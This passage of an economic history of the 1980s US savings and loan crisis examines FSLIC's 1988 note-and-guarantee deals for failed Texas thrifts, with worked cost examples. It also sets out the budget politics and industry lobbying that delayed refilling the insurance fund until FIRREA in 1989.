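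FSLIC got control over new lending, which mattered because bad managers had caused many of the failures. Wolf (1989), in *Failed Financial Institutions*, reviewed 26 failed thrifts and found insider abuse or fraud at all of them. The Bank Board's definition was broad, including speculative ventures and excessive pay, but examiners had recorded allegations of criminal misconduct at 19 of the 26.

New managers could stop the bad lending, but they could not earn interest on money that was already gone. A thrift with $100 million of deposits and $80 million of loans owes $8 million a year in interest if it pays depositors 8 percent. Its loans have to earn 10 percent to cover that, before it pays staff or rent. Many of its loans earn nothing, so it uses new deposits to pay interest to old depositors, and the shortfall grows. Delaying resolution therefore added to the cost even when the new managers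 were honest and competent.

### The 1988 deals

Texas had the largest concentration of failed thrifts. At the end of 1987, 125 of its 279 thrifts were insolvent under GAAP, and they held a third of the assets in insolvent thrifts nationwide. On February 3, 1988, the Bank Board approved the Southwest Plan, under which FSLIC would combine these thrifts into groups and sell each group to an investor or another thrift. *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Gattuso and Buttarazzi (1988), reports that the Board at first expected the plan to cost $6 billion to $7 billion. By the end of the year, FSLIC had sold or merged 87 Texas thrifts in 15 deals and estimated the cost at about $25 billion.

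FSLIC could not pay buyers that much in cash, so it gave them long-term commitments. GAO's *Thrift Resolutions* (1990) describes the usual terms. The buyer took over the deposits and loans and put in some capital. FSLIC gave the buyer an interest-bearing note equal to the failed thrift's reported negative tangible net worth. Failed thrifts usually had not yet recorded all their losses, so the note covered only part of the shortfall.

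The rest was in the thrift's worst loans and properties, which the agreements called covered assets. FSLIC guaranteed a set yield on these assets and paid the buyer the difference if they earned less. If the buyer sold one for less than its guaranteed value, generally its original cost, FSLIC covered that loss too. The note, the guaranteed yield and the cover for losses accounted for more than 90 percent of FSLIC's expected cost.

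The interest on the notes and the guaranteed yields both rose and fell with what thrifts in the region paid for their funds. In the Southwest Plan deals that GAO examined, the guaranteed yield started 2.2 to 2.75 percentage points above the average Texas cost of funds, and the margin narrowed to 0.9 to 2 points by the tenth year. FSLIC's weak finances made its notes harder to place, and Gattuso and Buttarazzi reported that some investors were reluctant to accept them.

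GAO's *Issues Involving FHLBB Accountability and Control Policies* (May 1988) found few controls on how many notes FSLIC could issue or how much federal money they committed. By early October, FSLIC had issued $10 billion in notes that year, according to GAO's *Budgetary Implications of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (1988). The notes also had advantages in the federal budget.

### Paying now or over ten years

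Suppose a failed thrift owes its depositors $100 million. It records its loans at $90 million, but they would sell for only $80 million. The good loans are recorded at $60 million and are worth that much. The bad ones are recorded at $30 million but are worth only $20 million.

If FSLIC has the cash, it pays a buyer $20 million to take over the deposits and all the loans, and owes nothing more.

Because FSLIC lacks the cash, it gives the buyer a ten-year note for $10 million to cover the shortfall on the thrift's books. If thrifts pay 8 percent for their funds and the note pays half a point more, the interest is $850,000 a year. FSLIC also guarantees a yield of 10 percent on the $30 million of bad loans, or $3 million a year. The loans bring in $1.6 million, which is 8 percent of what they are worth, so FSLIC pays the other $1.4 million. After ten years the buyer sells them for $20 million,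 and FSLIC covers the $10 million loss.

| FSLIC's payments ($ million) | Cash deal | Note and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 20.0 | 0 |
| Interest on the note, years 1 to 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Guaranteed yield, years 1 to 10 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Repayment of the note, year 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Loss on the bad loans, year 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| **Total cash** | **20.0** | **42.5** |
| **Present value at 8 percent** | **20.0** | **24.4** |

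Adding up the cash makes the second deal look worse than it is, because FSLIC keeps its $20 million for up to ten years. The present value corrects for this. It is the sum FSLIC would have to set aside now, earning 8 percent, to make all the later payments:

$$PV=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{0.85+1.40}{1.08^t}+\frac{10+10}{1.08^{10}}\approx 24.4$$

By this measure, the note and guarantees cost $4.4 million more than the cash deal. The whole difference comes from the premiums above 8 percent. The half point on the note adds about $0.3 million, and the two points on the bad loans add about $4.0 million (figures are rounded). Some of this money pays for work that somebody would have had to do anyway, such as managing the loans and selling the properties. FSLIC could not tell GAO how much of the premium on its actual deals would be profit for the buyers.

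The $24.4 million is also less certain than the $20 million. If thrifts' cost of funds rises by one percentage point, FSLIC pays another $400,000 a year. If the bad loans turn out to be worth $15 million instead of $20 million, the present value of its payments rises by $5 million. A buyer who had taken $20 million in cash would have borne both risks. The FDIC later estimated that, under the actual agreements, a 1 percent change in the sale value of covered assets would change FSLIC's payments by about $240 million.

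The buyer also has a reason to keep the bad loans. If it sells them after three years for the same $20 million, the present value of FSLIC's cost falls by about $2.5 million, but the buyer loses a premium of $600,000 a year for seven years.

Buyers also received tax breaks, which cost the Treasury money instead of FSLIC. Suppose a buyer sells bad loans for $10 million less than their recorded value. FSLIC reimburses the $10 million, and the buyer pays no tax on the reimbursement. The buyer can also deduct the same $10 million, which saves it up to $3.4 million at the 34 percent corporate rate. Buyers could also deduct many of the failed thrift's past losses. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, estimated that the tax benefits of the 1988 deals were worth $7 billion to $8 billion in present value, while FSLIC estimated $5.7 billion. FSLIC recovered part of this through agreements to share the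 savings. In his testimony *Failed Thrifts*, Bowsher (1989) said that FSLIC had not made its own estimate until January 1989, after it had signed the deals.

### How many thrifts, and at what cost

Published figures for 1988 differ widely, mostly because they cover different groups of thrifts and because some are totals of future payments while others are present values.

| What the figures cover | Thrifts | Present value ($ billion) | Total cash ($ billion) | Source |
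|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas deals in 1988 | 87 | 25 | 44 | Wolf |
| Thrifts sold to buyers in 1988 | 179 | 28.4 | not given | Bowsher |
| All FSLIC actions in 1988 | about 220 | 37 | 62 | Bowsher |
| Assistance agreements, January 1988 to August 1989 | 199 | not given | 61.9 | GAO |

The third row is the best total for the year. Wolf gives the exact count as 222 and notes that FSLIC acted on three thrifts twice. About 180 of the thrifts went to buyers. FSLIC combined another 18 into a few new thrifts with new managers because it had not found permanent buyers. Liquidations probably make up most of the remaining two dozen or so. FSLIC had earlier estimated the cost of the 222 at about $15 billion, less than half the $37 billion it now reported.

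The totals in the last two rows are almost the same, although the last row leaves out liquidations and includes a few agreements from 1989. They probably rest on the same FSLIC estimates. By March 1990 the FDIC, which had taken over the agreements, put the total at $67 billion. Of the $5.1 billion increase, $2.3 billion came from a different way of estimating one large California deal, and $1.9 billion came from audits showing that FSLIC owed larger notes than it had expected.

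The FDIC's history gives different figures for 1988, with 190 failures at a cost of $46.7 billion. The higher cost for fewer thrifts probably reflects later estimates. *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article, reports that FSLIC spent about $55 billion on all 546 thrifts it resolved from 1980 to 1989. The FDIC's cost figures for 1980 to 1987 total $27 billion, which leaves $28 billion for 1988 and 1989, very close to Bowsher's present value for the thrifts that FSLIC sold in 1988.

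FSLIC rushed to complete many of the deals at the end of 1988, probably partly because the tax benefits were due to fall by half for deals signed in 1989. It sold 75 thrifts in December alone. The television program The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour put the cost of those sales at more than $16 billion, while the buyers contributed just under $2 billion.

### The Bank Board's defense and GAO's objections

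The Bank Board's chairman, Danny Wall, told senators in May 1988 that FSLIC could resolve all 511 troubled thrifts within five years by issuing notes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *S&L Industry Is Solvent, Bank Board Chief Reports*. According to the article, he expected $30.2 billion of income over two years. The two-year period is almost certainly a mistake for a longer one, since FSLIC's own estimate, cited by Wolf, was $27 billion over eleven years.

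The Board argued that merging insolvent thrifts and bringing in healthy institutions or new capital would produce viable businesses. It also wanted to close duplicate branches, find better managers, and give FSLIC a share of future profits. Some of this had happened by February 1989, when FSLIC reported that the new Texas thrifts had closed 167 branches and that operating expenses in the first five deals had fallen by a third relative to assets. FSLIC acquired the right to buy a stake in nearly all the new thrifts, although it valued its profit shares and stock rights at only about $400 million. Most notes also let FSLIC repay early without a penalty, so it could stop paying the premiums once it had cash.

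Another argument for the deals is that FSLIC's realistic alternative was to leave the thrifts open. In 1987 the thrifts in its caseload lost tangible net worth equal to about 12 percent of their assets. At that rate, a thrift with $90 million of recorded assets would have lost about $11 million. Even if half of that loss dated from earlier years and had only just been recorded, a deal that cost an extra $4.4 million would have paid for itself within a year, provided the new owners stopped the losses.

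GAO (1989) doubted that they would. It found the new Texas thrifts thinly capitalized, with a median projected capital of 2.2 percent in their first year, and an owner with little money at stake has less reason to be careful. For most of the new thrifts GAO examined, FSLIC's payments would provide more than half of gross income for the first five years. Many of the deals also came with promises of forbearance, meaning that supervisors would not enforce certain rules, including capital requirements. Wolf asked why a thrift that FSLIC had supposedly resolved still needed forbearance.

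GAO also objected to the incentives in the agreements. The guaranteed yield on a bad asset could be higher than what the buyer would earn by selling it and reinvesting the money. A buyer that made the asset more profitable replaced FSLIC's tax-free payments with taxable income. If the buyer sold the asset, a lower price meant a larger tax deduction. The FDIC (1990) similarly told Congress that the agreements favored maintaining the income from problem assets over resolving them cheaply, and that some buyers seemed more interested in the tax benefits than in running a thrift.

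FSLIC kept the power to approve budgets and order sales, but using it would have taken a large staff. Five of the deals it completed before December covered more than 87,000 assets. Three of those deals included 552 assets large enough to need individual plans. FSLIC had nine employees in Dallas to review plans and payments for the Texas deals.

Bowsher reported that, counting lost taxes, liquidation might have cost the government less in as many as a third of the 12 deals GAO examined. The law did not require FSLIC to count those taxes, and Bank Board officials said they had included the tax benefits in the negotiations like any other asset. If the remaining deals cost no more than liquidation, the method was not always wasteful. GAO also found that FSLIC lacked the cash for major liquidations in Texas, so liquidation was not a real option for many of the deals.

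FSLIC could probably have run a more open process for choosing buyers in Texas, even though it was short of cash. Most bidders made their first offers without knowing which thrifts were for sale or what condition they were in. In one case, FSLIC chose a thrift to buy a package of others, then discovered that the buyer was itself insolvent and added it to the package. Without asking anyone else to bid, it sold the enlarged package to an investor who had planned to back the failed buyer. FSLIC was just as short of cash when it ran a more open process for a deal outside the Southwest Plan. It invited 239 investors to a conference, gave the 25 who came detailed financial information, and let bidders inspect the thrifts' accounts. It received three proposals.

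By the end of July 1990, the government had taken control of four of the thrifts created or assisted by these deals, and FSLIC's successor was still making payments to them. As of that March, another $58 billion in payments remained due under the agreements. GAO's *Resolving the Savings and Loan Crisis* (1989) had argued that the insurance funds should have enough money to pay the full cost of resolutions openly, instead of relying on tax breaks and subsidies that lasted up to ten years. The government could have cut the cost of the existing deals by repaying the notes early and buying back the covered assets, but that also required cash FSLIC did not have.

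## Why the fund was not refilled before 1989

FSLIC lacked the cash to close the failed thrifts from at least 1982, but Congress did not vote it new money until August 1987, and then approved less than half of what the Bank Board said FSLIC needed. Taxpayers' money came in 1989. The thrifts could have paid higher premiums, or the Treasury could have lent to FSLIC, and Congress could have approved either one earlier. But officials had to say how much the failed thrifts would cost before they could ask the thrifts, the Treasury or Congress for enough money, and for much of the decade they described the problem as temporary or manageable.

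### Cash, notes and the deficit

In the early 1980s, a Cabinet council under Treasury Secretary Donald Regan set the Reagan administration's thrift policy. Its members included senior officials from the White House and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. According to the FDIC history, they firmly opposed spending federal cash on failed thrifts and did not want to alarm the public by closing many of them. The Treasury and OMB urged the Bank Board to use notes and forbearance, which did not immediately add to the deficit.

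Thrifts paid FSLIC's premiums, but its spending counted in the federal budget. If FSLIC paid a buyer $20 million in cash to take over a failed thrift, that year's deficit rose by $20 million, even when the money came from premiums saved in earlier years. Giving the buyer a $20 million note instead raised the deficit only by the yearly interest until FSLIC repaid the note. GAO reported that the budget treated FSLIC's two loans through the Home Loan Banks, one for $200 million and one for $700 million, inconsistently, showing one as spending and the other as a guarantee.

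An essay from the American Historical Association is harsher about the administration's motives. It claims that Reagan and his vice president, George Bush, decided in 1981 that admitting to a $50 billion bailout would be political suicide, and postponed it until after their elections. The FDIC history partly supports this, since it also describes a wish to avoid public alarm. But many officials expected lower interest rates to repair most of the damage, so they would not have thought they were hiding a $50 billion bill.

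### What the thrifts could pay

By law, FSLIC could charge thrifts a regular premium of one-twelfth of 1 percent of their deposits each year, plus a special assessment of up to one-eighth of 1 percent. It had been charging both since 1985. Together they came to about $1.9 billion a year on the industry's $900 billion of deposits. In January 1987 the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, put the cost of the known problem thrifts at $23.5 billion. Thrifts would have needed more than twelve years to pay that at the maximum rates, even if the cost had stopped growing. Congress could have raised the limits, but the whole industry had earned only about $100 million in 1986.

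FSLIC had other legal sources of money, and GAO found a drawback in each. FSLIC could require every thrift to deposit 1 percent of its own deposits with the fund, which would have brought in $8 billion to $9 billion. The Bank Board said it could use this money only to meet short-term cash needs, not to resolve thrifts. The levy would also have cut every thrift's net worth. A merger with the FDIC would have given FSLIC access to about $19 billion in reserves, but that was less than the thrifts alone needed, and commercial banks had paid for those reserves.

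Some of the emergency loans required officials to say publicly how bad things were. The Treasury could buy up to $4 billion of the Home Loan Banks' debt, but only after the Treasury secretary and the Bank Board's chairman certified to Congress that other ways of raising money would not work. The Federal Reserve could accept a wider range of collateral if at least five members of its board found "unusual and exigent circumstances." Either step could have frightened depositors, and FSLIC would still have had to pay the money back.

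### The plan of 1986

In mid-1986 the Treasury and the Bank Board proposed to give FSLIC about $25 billion over five years. Treasury officials told GAO that the industry had to pay for the plan and that it could not raise the federal deficit. The second requirement had become stricter in 1985, when Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set yearly deficit targets and required automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded them by too much.

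To meet both conditions, the plan created a Financing Corporation outside the federal budget. The regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned, would contribute up to $3 billion from their retained earnings. The corporation would sell $15 billion of long-term bonds to investors and pass the proceeds to FSLIC. The other $10 billion would come from FSLIC's own income.

The Financing Corporation would use part of the $3 billion to make sure it could repay its bonds. It would buy zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest along the way but return a larger sum at the end. At 8 percent, the amount it would have to invest now to have $15 billion in 30 years is

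$$\frac{15}{1.08^{30}}\approx 1.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The interest on the $15 billion still had to be paid, and GAO estimated it at up to $1.2 billion a year. Under the first version of the plan, FSLIC would pay it out of its premiums. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, pointed out that these payments would count as federal spending. The sponsors then changed the plan so that thrifts would send part of their premiums straight to the Financing Corporation. Thrifts would pay the same amount, but the money for interest would no longer pass through the budget.

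GAO described a simpler and cheaper alternative, in which the Treasury would lend FSLIC the money and the industry would repay it. The only disadvantage GAO gave was that the deficit would rise by $15 billion as FSLIC spent the loan. *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis* (Ely 1986) estimated that borrowing outside the Treasury could add more than $1 billion to the cost. GAO assumed that the new bonds would pay half a percentage point more than Treasury bonds, or $75 million a year on $15 billion. Over 30 years, that has a present value of roughly $0.9 billion, so Ely's figure seems about right. Ely also quoted a CBO memo that called the plan a "budgetary gimmick."

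The plan would also have used up most of FSLIC's future income. In GAO's main simulation, interest on the bonds took 96 percent of premium income in the worst year. If deposits grew by 4 percent a year instead of 8, the interest took 125 percent. FSLIC would have had little left for thrifts that failed later, unless it kept the special assessment or made more from selling the assets of closed thrifts.

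Ely argued that even this plan was far too small. He put the cost of failed and failing thrifts at $29 billion in present value and the plan's resources at $12 billion. He apparently counted only the borrowed money, since $3 billion a year for five years is worth $12 billion at 8 percent. The planned $2 billion a year from FSLIC's income would add $8 billion. Of his $29 billion, $13 billion was for 730 thrifts that were weak but still solvent. The full plan might have covered the other $16 billion, which was for thrifts that were already insolvent, if FSLIC had acted quickly.

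Both houses of Congress passed versions of the plan in 1986, but disputes over unrelated amendments kept it from becoming law. The main dispute in 1987 was about commercial banks. According to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, that year's bill originally gave banks new powers in securities, insurance and real estate, but the final version temporarily stopped regulators from granting them. Some of the delay therefore had little to do with FSLIC or the size of its losses.

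### Why the thrifts fought it

The thrift industry, which had considerable influence in Congress, fought the plan hard in both years. It objected mainly that healthy thrifts would pay for failed ones. A thrift with $100 million in deposits paid about $83,000 a year in regular premiums and another $125,000 in special assessments, which a bank of the same size did not pay. The thrift would also lose income if its regional Home Loan Bank gave up earnings to the Financing Corporation. In 1985 those banks paid thrifts $795 million in dividends, more than a quarter of the $2.8 billion that Ely gives as the industry's total profit.

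Ely compared making healthy thrifts cover FSLIC's losses with taxing successful steel mills to cover the losses of failing ones, which the government did not do. Insurance normally works by pooling losses, but the healthy thrifts had never agreed to insure such risky lending and had no power to stop it. Ely accepted that they still owed something, because federal insurance had let them raise deposits more cheaply for years. He proposed that they move to the FDIC and pay FSLIC a fee of 0.5 percent of deposits when they left. Without a fee, the strongest thrifts would have had the most reason to leave, and the rest would have had to service the same debt from a smaller base.

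Healthy thrifts also stood to gain from a refill, because insolvent thrifts were offering high interest rates to attract deposits and forcing their competitors to match them. The FDIC history estimates that this raised rates in Texas by half a percentage point or more. That cost a thrift with $100 million in deposits at least $500,000 a year, four times the special assessment. A Texas thrift would therefore have saved money overall if its assessments had helped to close those competitors. Elsewhere the extra interest was probably smaller, and no thrift could be sure that FSLIC would use the money well enough to bring rates down.

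Insolvent thrifts had a simpler reason to oppose the plan, since FSLIC would have used the money to close or sell them. The Los Angeles Times' *Outlook Grim for Recovery of 445 Ailing S&Ls* reported in May 1987 that the industry and lawmakers from states with troubled thrifts favored forbearance. GAO said in the same article that forbearance was now unavoidable because FSLIC could not cover the cost of acting. A smaller refill would therefore keep more thrifts open even if Congress never voted on forbearance.

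### The case for a smaller refill

The U.S. League of Savings Institutions, the industry's main trade association, proposed a two-year program that would provide slightly less money than the administration's plan over the same period. GAO listed three arguments for a smaller plan. The problem might be smaller than many people believed. Less borrowing would tie up less of FSLIC's future income. And the Bank Board would have to return to Congress after two years, explain how it had spent the money, and justify any request for more.

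GAO thought the estimates of the problem ruled out the first two arguments, but it took the third seriously and agreed that the administration's plan gave Congress too little oversight. However, it warned that making the Bank Board return to Congress for more funding could cause a costly delay, and it saw no reason why Congress could not oversee a five-year program just as closely.

There were good reasons to distrust the Bank Board with a large sum. FSLIC expected to collect only about $5 billion of its $12 billion in claims on the assets of closed thrifts. It was also short of staff, so it could not have spent $25 billion at once. GAO later found poor controls and limited competition in the 1988 deals, which makes the League's argument look stronger.

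The limit on FSLIC's borrowing did not restrict what it could promise to pay, and its 1988 deals committed it to pay far more than it had in cash. Congress had less control over those promises than it would have had over a large fund released in stages. Congress could have addressed the concern about oversight by approving the full amount and requiring a review before each payment, and FSLIC would not have had to argue for its money again.

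### The Act of 1987

By May 1987 the House had voted to let FSLIC borrow $5 billion and the Senate had voted for $7.5 billion. The administration still wanted $15 billion over five years. *Statement of Administration Policy* (Reagan, 1987) warned that too little money now would increase the final cost of insolvent thrifts, and said the president's senior advisers would recommend that he veto a bill without the full amount.

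The final bill, the Competitive Equality Banking Act, let FSLIC raise $10.825 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any twelve months. It used the Financing Corporation from the 1986 plan, so thrifts would pay the interest. The law also temporarily stopped thrifts from leaving FSLIC and set exit fees for those that left later. The House approved it 382 to 12, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 279* (1987), and Reagan signed it on August 10.

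The Act's yearly borrowing limit was higher than the $3 billion a year in the administration's plan. Over the first three years, the Act could provide $10.8 billion of borrowed money and the administration's plan $9 billion, but the Act's money would then run out. In that sense, Congress had partly adopted the League's idea of a shorter program. Both versions were slow compared with the losses. GAO estimated that the 445 insolvent thrifts were losing more than $5 billion a year, which was more than FSLIC could borrow in a year. Gray gave a lower figure of $2.2 billion a year for a group of 347 problem thrifts.

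Officials had been open with Congress about the shortage in 1987. The Bank Board had published its $23.5 billion estimate, and the administration had explained why a small refill would cost more. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) blamed both FSLIC for leaving insolvent thrifts open and Congress for refusing to give it enough money and staff to deal with them. The industry's lobbying probably explains more of the 1987 decision than a lack of information does.

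President Reagan and Congress agreed that taxpayers should not pay to refill the fund. In his signing statement, Reagan said the guiding principle was to avoid a taxpayer bailout of "an industry that has the wherewithal to help itself," and that Congress was to rely on the industry's money "now and in the future" (Reagan Library, 1987).

This principle limited the size of any refill. At the 7.8 percent interest GAO assumed for the Financing Corporation's bonds, $1.9 billion a year in premiums could pay the interest on about $24 billion of debt, with nothing left for FSLIC's other costs. The regular premium alone could support a little under $10 billion of debt, close to what Congress approved. Growth in deposits would have raised both figures, and healthy thrifts leaving FSLIC would have lowered them. But once the estimated cost was well above $24 billion, no plan that relied only on the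 industry could have paid it promptly. Anyone who accepted such an estimate would have had to ask taxpayers for the difference.

### The quiet year

In May 1988, GAO's upper estimate of FSLIC's costs was $36 billion, well above the roughly $28 billion that FSLIC expected over the next ten years from premiums and the borrowing Congress had approved, the Los Angeles Times reported. As long as the Bank Board defended FSLIC's own estimate of $22 billion, it could say that FSLIC had enough money and did not have to go back to Congress.

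At a Senate Banking Committee hearing that month, Wolf of GAO urged Congress to act quickly if it decided FSLIC needed more. The committee's chairman, William Proxmire, said there was "absolutely no doubt" that Congress stood behind the industry and that deposits were safe. The committee's senior Republican, Jake Garn, asked colleagues not to panic the public or exaggerate the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&Ls Will Need More Insurance Help*.

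Garn's worry was reasonable. A few years earlier, depositors in Ohio and Maryland had lost confidence in their thrifts and rushed to withdraw their money, and FSLIC did not have the cash to handle a national run. Proxmire's assurance may have helped prevent one. It also meant that taxpayers would pay if FSLIC could not, though he gave no amount and proposed no way to raise the money.

The federal budget gave officials another reason to keep the estimates low. By 1988 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was including FSLIC's notes in its budget estimates. In July it raised its estimate for the notes to $5.8 billion, but FSLIC had issued $10 billion by early October. On October 5, GAO warned that OMB's estimate of FSLIC's spending for fiscal 1989 was also too low and could affect the deficit calculations. Ten days later, the *Final OMB Sequester Report to the President and Congress for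 FY 1989* (1988) put the deficit below the $146 billion threshold for automatic spending cuts. The timing does not prove that OMB kept its FSLIC estimate low on purpose, but a realistic estimate would have brought the forecast deficit closer to the threshold a few weeks before a presidential election.

The notes later lost much of their budget advantage. GAO's *Financial Issues*, published in February 1989, says that new rules required FSLIC to record notes as federal spending. FSLIC could record the spending for its guarantees at any time during the agreement.

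Neither party made thrifts an issue in the campaign. The FDIC history gives three reasons. Wall, the Bank Board's chairman, had successfully played down the problem. Politicians were reluctant to admit that taxpayers would have to pay. And both parties were open to criticism for their earlier actions, so neither could safely blame the other. Voters could have learned from GAO's public testimony in October how many insolvent thrifts were still open and how large their shortfall was.

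### The plan and the law of 1989

By late January 1989, GAO estimated that the 350 insolvent thrifts still open would cost at least $77 billion. The Savings & Loan Reporter (1989) reported that FSLIC expected to have $27 billion available through 1998, which left a gap of $50 billion. On February 6, seventeen days after taking office, President Bush proposed borrowing $50 billion to close or sell failed thrifts. He also accepted that the Treasury would pay most of the cost.

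The next table compares the new money in each proposal with estimates of the need. The share in the last column excludes FSLIC's own income, so it somewhat understates the money available.

| Date and proposal | New money ($ billion) | Estimate of need ($ billion) | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1982, no proposal | 0 | 25 (national commission, made in 1993) | 0% |
| Mid-1986, administration's plan | 15 | 16 to 22 (FSLIC), 29 (Ely) | 52% to 94% |
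| May 1987, House bill | 5 | 23.5 (Bank Board) | 21% |
| May 1987, Senate bill | 7.5 | 23.5 (Bank Board) | 32% |
| August 1987, Act | 10.8 | 23.5 (Bank Board) | 46% |
| May 1988, no proposal | 0 | 22 (FSLIC), up to 36 or more (GAO) | 0% |
| February 1989, Bush plan | 50 | 77 (GAO) | 65% |
| August 1989, law | 50 | At least 85, after FSLIC's income (GAO) | at most 59% |

The estimates cover different groups of thrifts, so only large differences in the last column mean much. The 1986 plan, with its $10 billion from FSLIC's income, would have covered FSLIC's own estimate of the need. The Bush plan and FSLIC's expected income together came to exactly $77 billion, but within weeks, on February 22, GAO raised its estimate and said that FSLIC needed at least $85 billion more than it expected to receive over ten years.

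The Bush plan raised the $50 billion through another borrowing corporation outside the budget. The corporation would pass the money to the agency closing the thrifts, and the budget would count it as income to the agency, which canceled out most of the agency's spending. Blum (1989), the acting director of CBO, calculated that the government would pay out about $84 billion over three years while the budget showed only $18 billion. The plan also raised commercial banks' insurance premiums, which counted as government income. Through 1994, the plan appeared to cut federal spending by $2.5 billion compared with Reagan's last budget.

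However, Blum expected the Treasury to provide more than 70 percent of the resources over the life of the plan. He also thought the corporation belonged in the budget, because federal officials would control it and the Treasury would pay most of its interest. Direct borrowing by the Treasury would save $100 million to $200 million a year and could start sooner.

Blum argued that the deficit law did not need to prevent a rescue, because Congress could borrow through the Treasury and count only the interest, not the rescue itself, toward the deficit. He reasoned that the government had already guaranteed the deposits, so borrowing to honor the guarantee replaced one liability with another. Most of the money would go back into mortgages, government bonds and similar assets, with little effect on the economy. GAO similarly suggested raising the deficit targets. Blum acknowledged that an exemption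 might set a bad precedent, but he said the same of creating a corporation to keep spending off the books.

If Blum was right about the economics, the argument also applied to the Treasury loan that the administration had ruled out in 1986, and the loan's $15 billion effect on the deficit would have been mostly a matter of accounting. The loan would still have shown that the government, and not just the industry, was backing FSLIC.

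In August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). It authorized $50 billion, including $30 billion from bonds, but by April 1990 GAO was reporting that the cleanup would need more. The law abolished FSLIC and the Bank Board, moved thrift deposit insurance to a separate fund under the FDIC, and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell the failed thrifts.

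## Whether lack of money caused the delay, and what the delay cost

FSLIC was short of money for most of the 1980s, but that does not prove that the shortage kept failed thrifts open. Officials may have waited because they expected the thrifts to recover, feared that admitting the losses would hurt their careers, or gave in to politicians who wanted a delay. Expecting recovery was probably the main reason until about 1983, and lack of money mattered more from about 1985. Most researchers think the delay raised the final cost, but estimates of the increase range from nothing to more than half of the total.

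### Hope, careers and politics

In the 1970s the Bank Board acted quickly when a thrift fell below its capital requirement. GAO called the 1982 decision to delay action an "explicit choice" by regulators and Congress, who wanted to give interest rates time to fall and thrifts time to use their new lending powers. By 1986 rates had fallen and most thrifts were earning healthy profits. If the Bank Board had been waiting only for that, it would then have closed the thrifts that had not recovered.

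Of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982, only 25 had fully recovered by September 1986, meaning they were profitable and had net worth above 3 percent of assets. Another 32 were losing money and had net worth below minus 3 percent. FSLIC had found that bad loans were at least as likely to get worse as to get better, so the hope of recovery was no longer a good reason to wait.

In May 1987 GAO wrote that forbearance "may no longer be a matter of choice but a necessity." Two weeks earlier, the Bank Board's chairman had testified that FSLIC had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities, while it insured about $900 billion of deposits. GAO based its judgment on the fund's condition, not on records of why the Board had left particular thrifts open. Bank Board officials raised no substantive objection, but they had reason to welcome an explanation that made Congress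 responsible.

Kane argues that officials delayed to protect themselves. An official who closes a thrift takes the blame immediately, while the cost of leaving it open may fall on a successor. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) argues that lenient accounting let FSLIC avoid recording the industry's losses, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. This argument fits the Bank Board's low estimates in 1988 better than its conduct in January 1987, when Gray publicly put the cost at $23.5 billion and asked for more money than Congress wanted to give. As Kane's theory would suggest, a new president accepted in 1989 that taxpayers would have to pay, but closures had already increased sharply in 1988 under his predecessor.

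DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, accept much of Kane's argument. But they add that regulators could not have closed large numbers of thrifts in the early 1980s even if doing so had been in their own interest, because the president would not ask for the money and Congress would not provide it. In that sense, political pressure and lack of money were partly the same cause of the delay.

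Politicians also limited the number of examiners. Hundtofte's *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (2017) reports that the Bank Board moved its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks in 1985 to get around federal budget restrictions. The economist James Tobin recalled that when FDIC chairman William Seidman asked the White House for more regulators, he got the reply, "Perhaps you don't understand what administration you are working for."

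Lack of cash did not make closures impossible, though. According to figures in Kane and Yu, FSLIC resolved 31 thrifts with $5.6 billion in assets in 1985, when it still reported positive reserves. It began 1988 with a deficit of $13.7 billion and resolved 205 thrifts with $100.7 billion in assets that year, using notes and guarantees. The Bank Board might have done more of this earlier. But buyers had to believe that somebody would honor the notes, and by 1988 Congress had given them more reason to.

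### The 71 worst cases of 1984

The FDIC history claims that FSLIC could not have closed even the 71 thrifts that were insolvent under the Bank Board's own lenient rules at the end of 1984. Those thrifts had $14.8 billion in assets, and FSLIC had $5.6 billion in reserves. Whether the claim is right depends on how much FSLIC would have lost on each dollar of those assets.

| Assumed loss rate | Where the rate comes from | Cost of closing the 71 ($ billion) | Share of reserves |
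|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | FSLIC's average in 1984 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 34.8% | FSLIC's average in 1987 | 5.2 | 92% |
| 50% | Liquidations in 1986 | 7.4 | 132% |

At the average loss rate for 1984, FSLIC could have covered the loss and still had more than $3 billion in reserves. The 71 thrifts were probably worse than average, since they were insolvent even under generous accounting. Still, the loss rate would have had to reach 38 percent to use up the reserves.

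The claim is more plausible for cash. In early 1981 FSLIC had to put up cash equal to 58 percent of the assets of the thrifts it dealt with. At that rate, it would have needed $8.6 billion to close the 71, before selling any of their loans. But it could have closed them in stages, or found buyers for more of the loans. So lack of money is a good explanation for leaving most of the 434 insolvent thrifts open in 1984, but a weaker one for the worst 71.

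### Similar thrifts with a richer insurer

Savings banks, most of them in the Northeast, were also thrifts that took deposits and made long mortgages much as savings and loans did, and high interest rates hurt both. But the FDIC insured many savings banks, while FSLIC insured the savings and loans. If lack of money caused the delay, we would expect the FDIC to have acted faster than FSLIC.

Hundtofte gives figures for the two insurers around 1980. FSLIC had about $6 billion and 34 employees, and dealing with all its insolvent institutions would have cost more than $25 billion. The FDIC had $11 billion and more than 3,500 employees, including 460 who specialized in liquidating banks, and faced costs of about $11 billion. The staff figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the Bank Board employed thrift examiners separately from FSLIC. But FSLIC had only about a quarter of the money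 it needed, while the FDIC had roughly enough to cover its expected losses.

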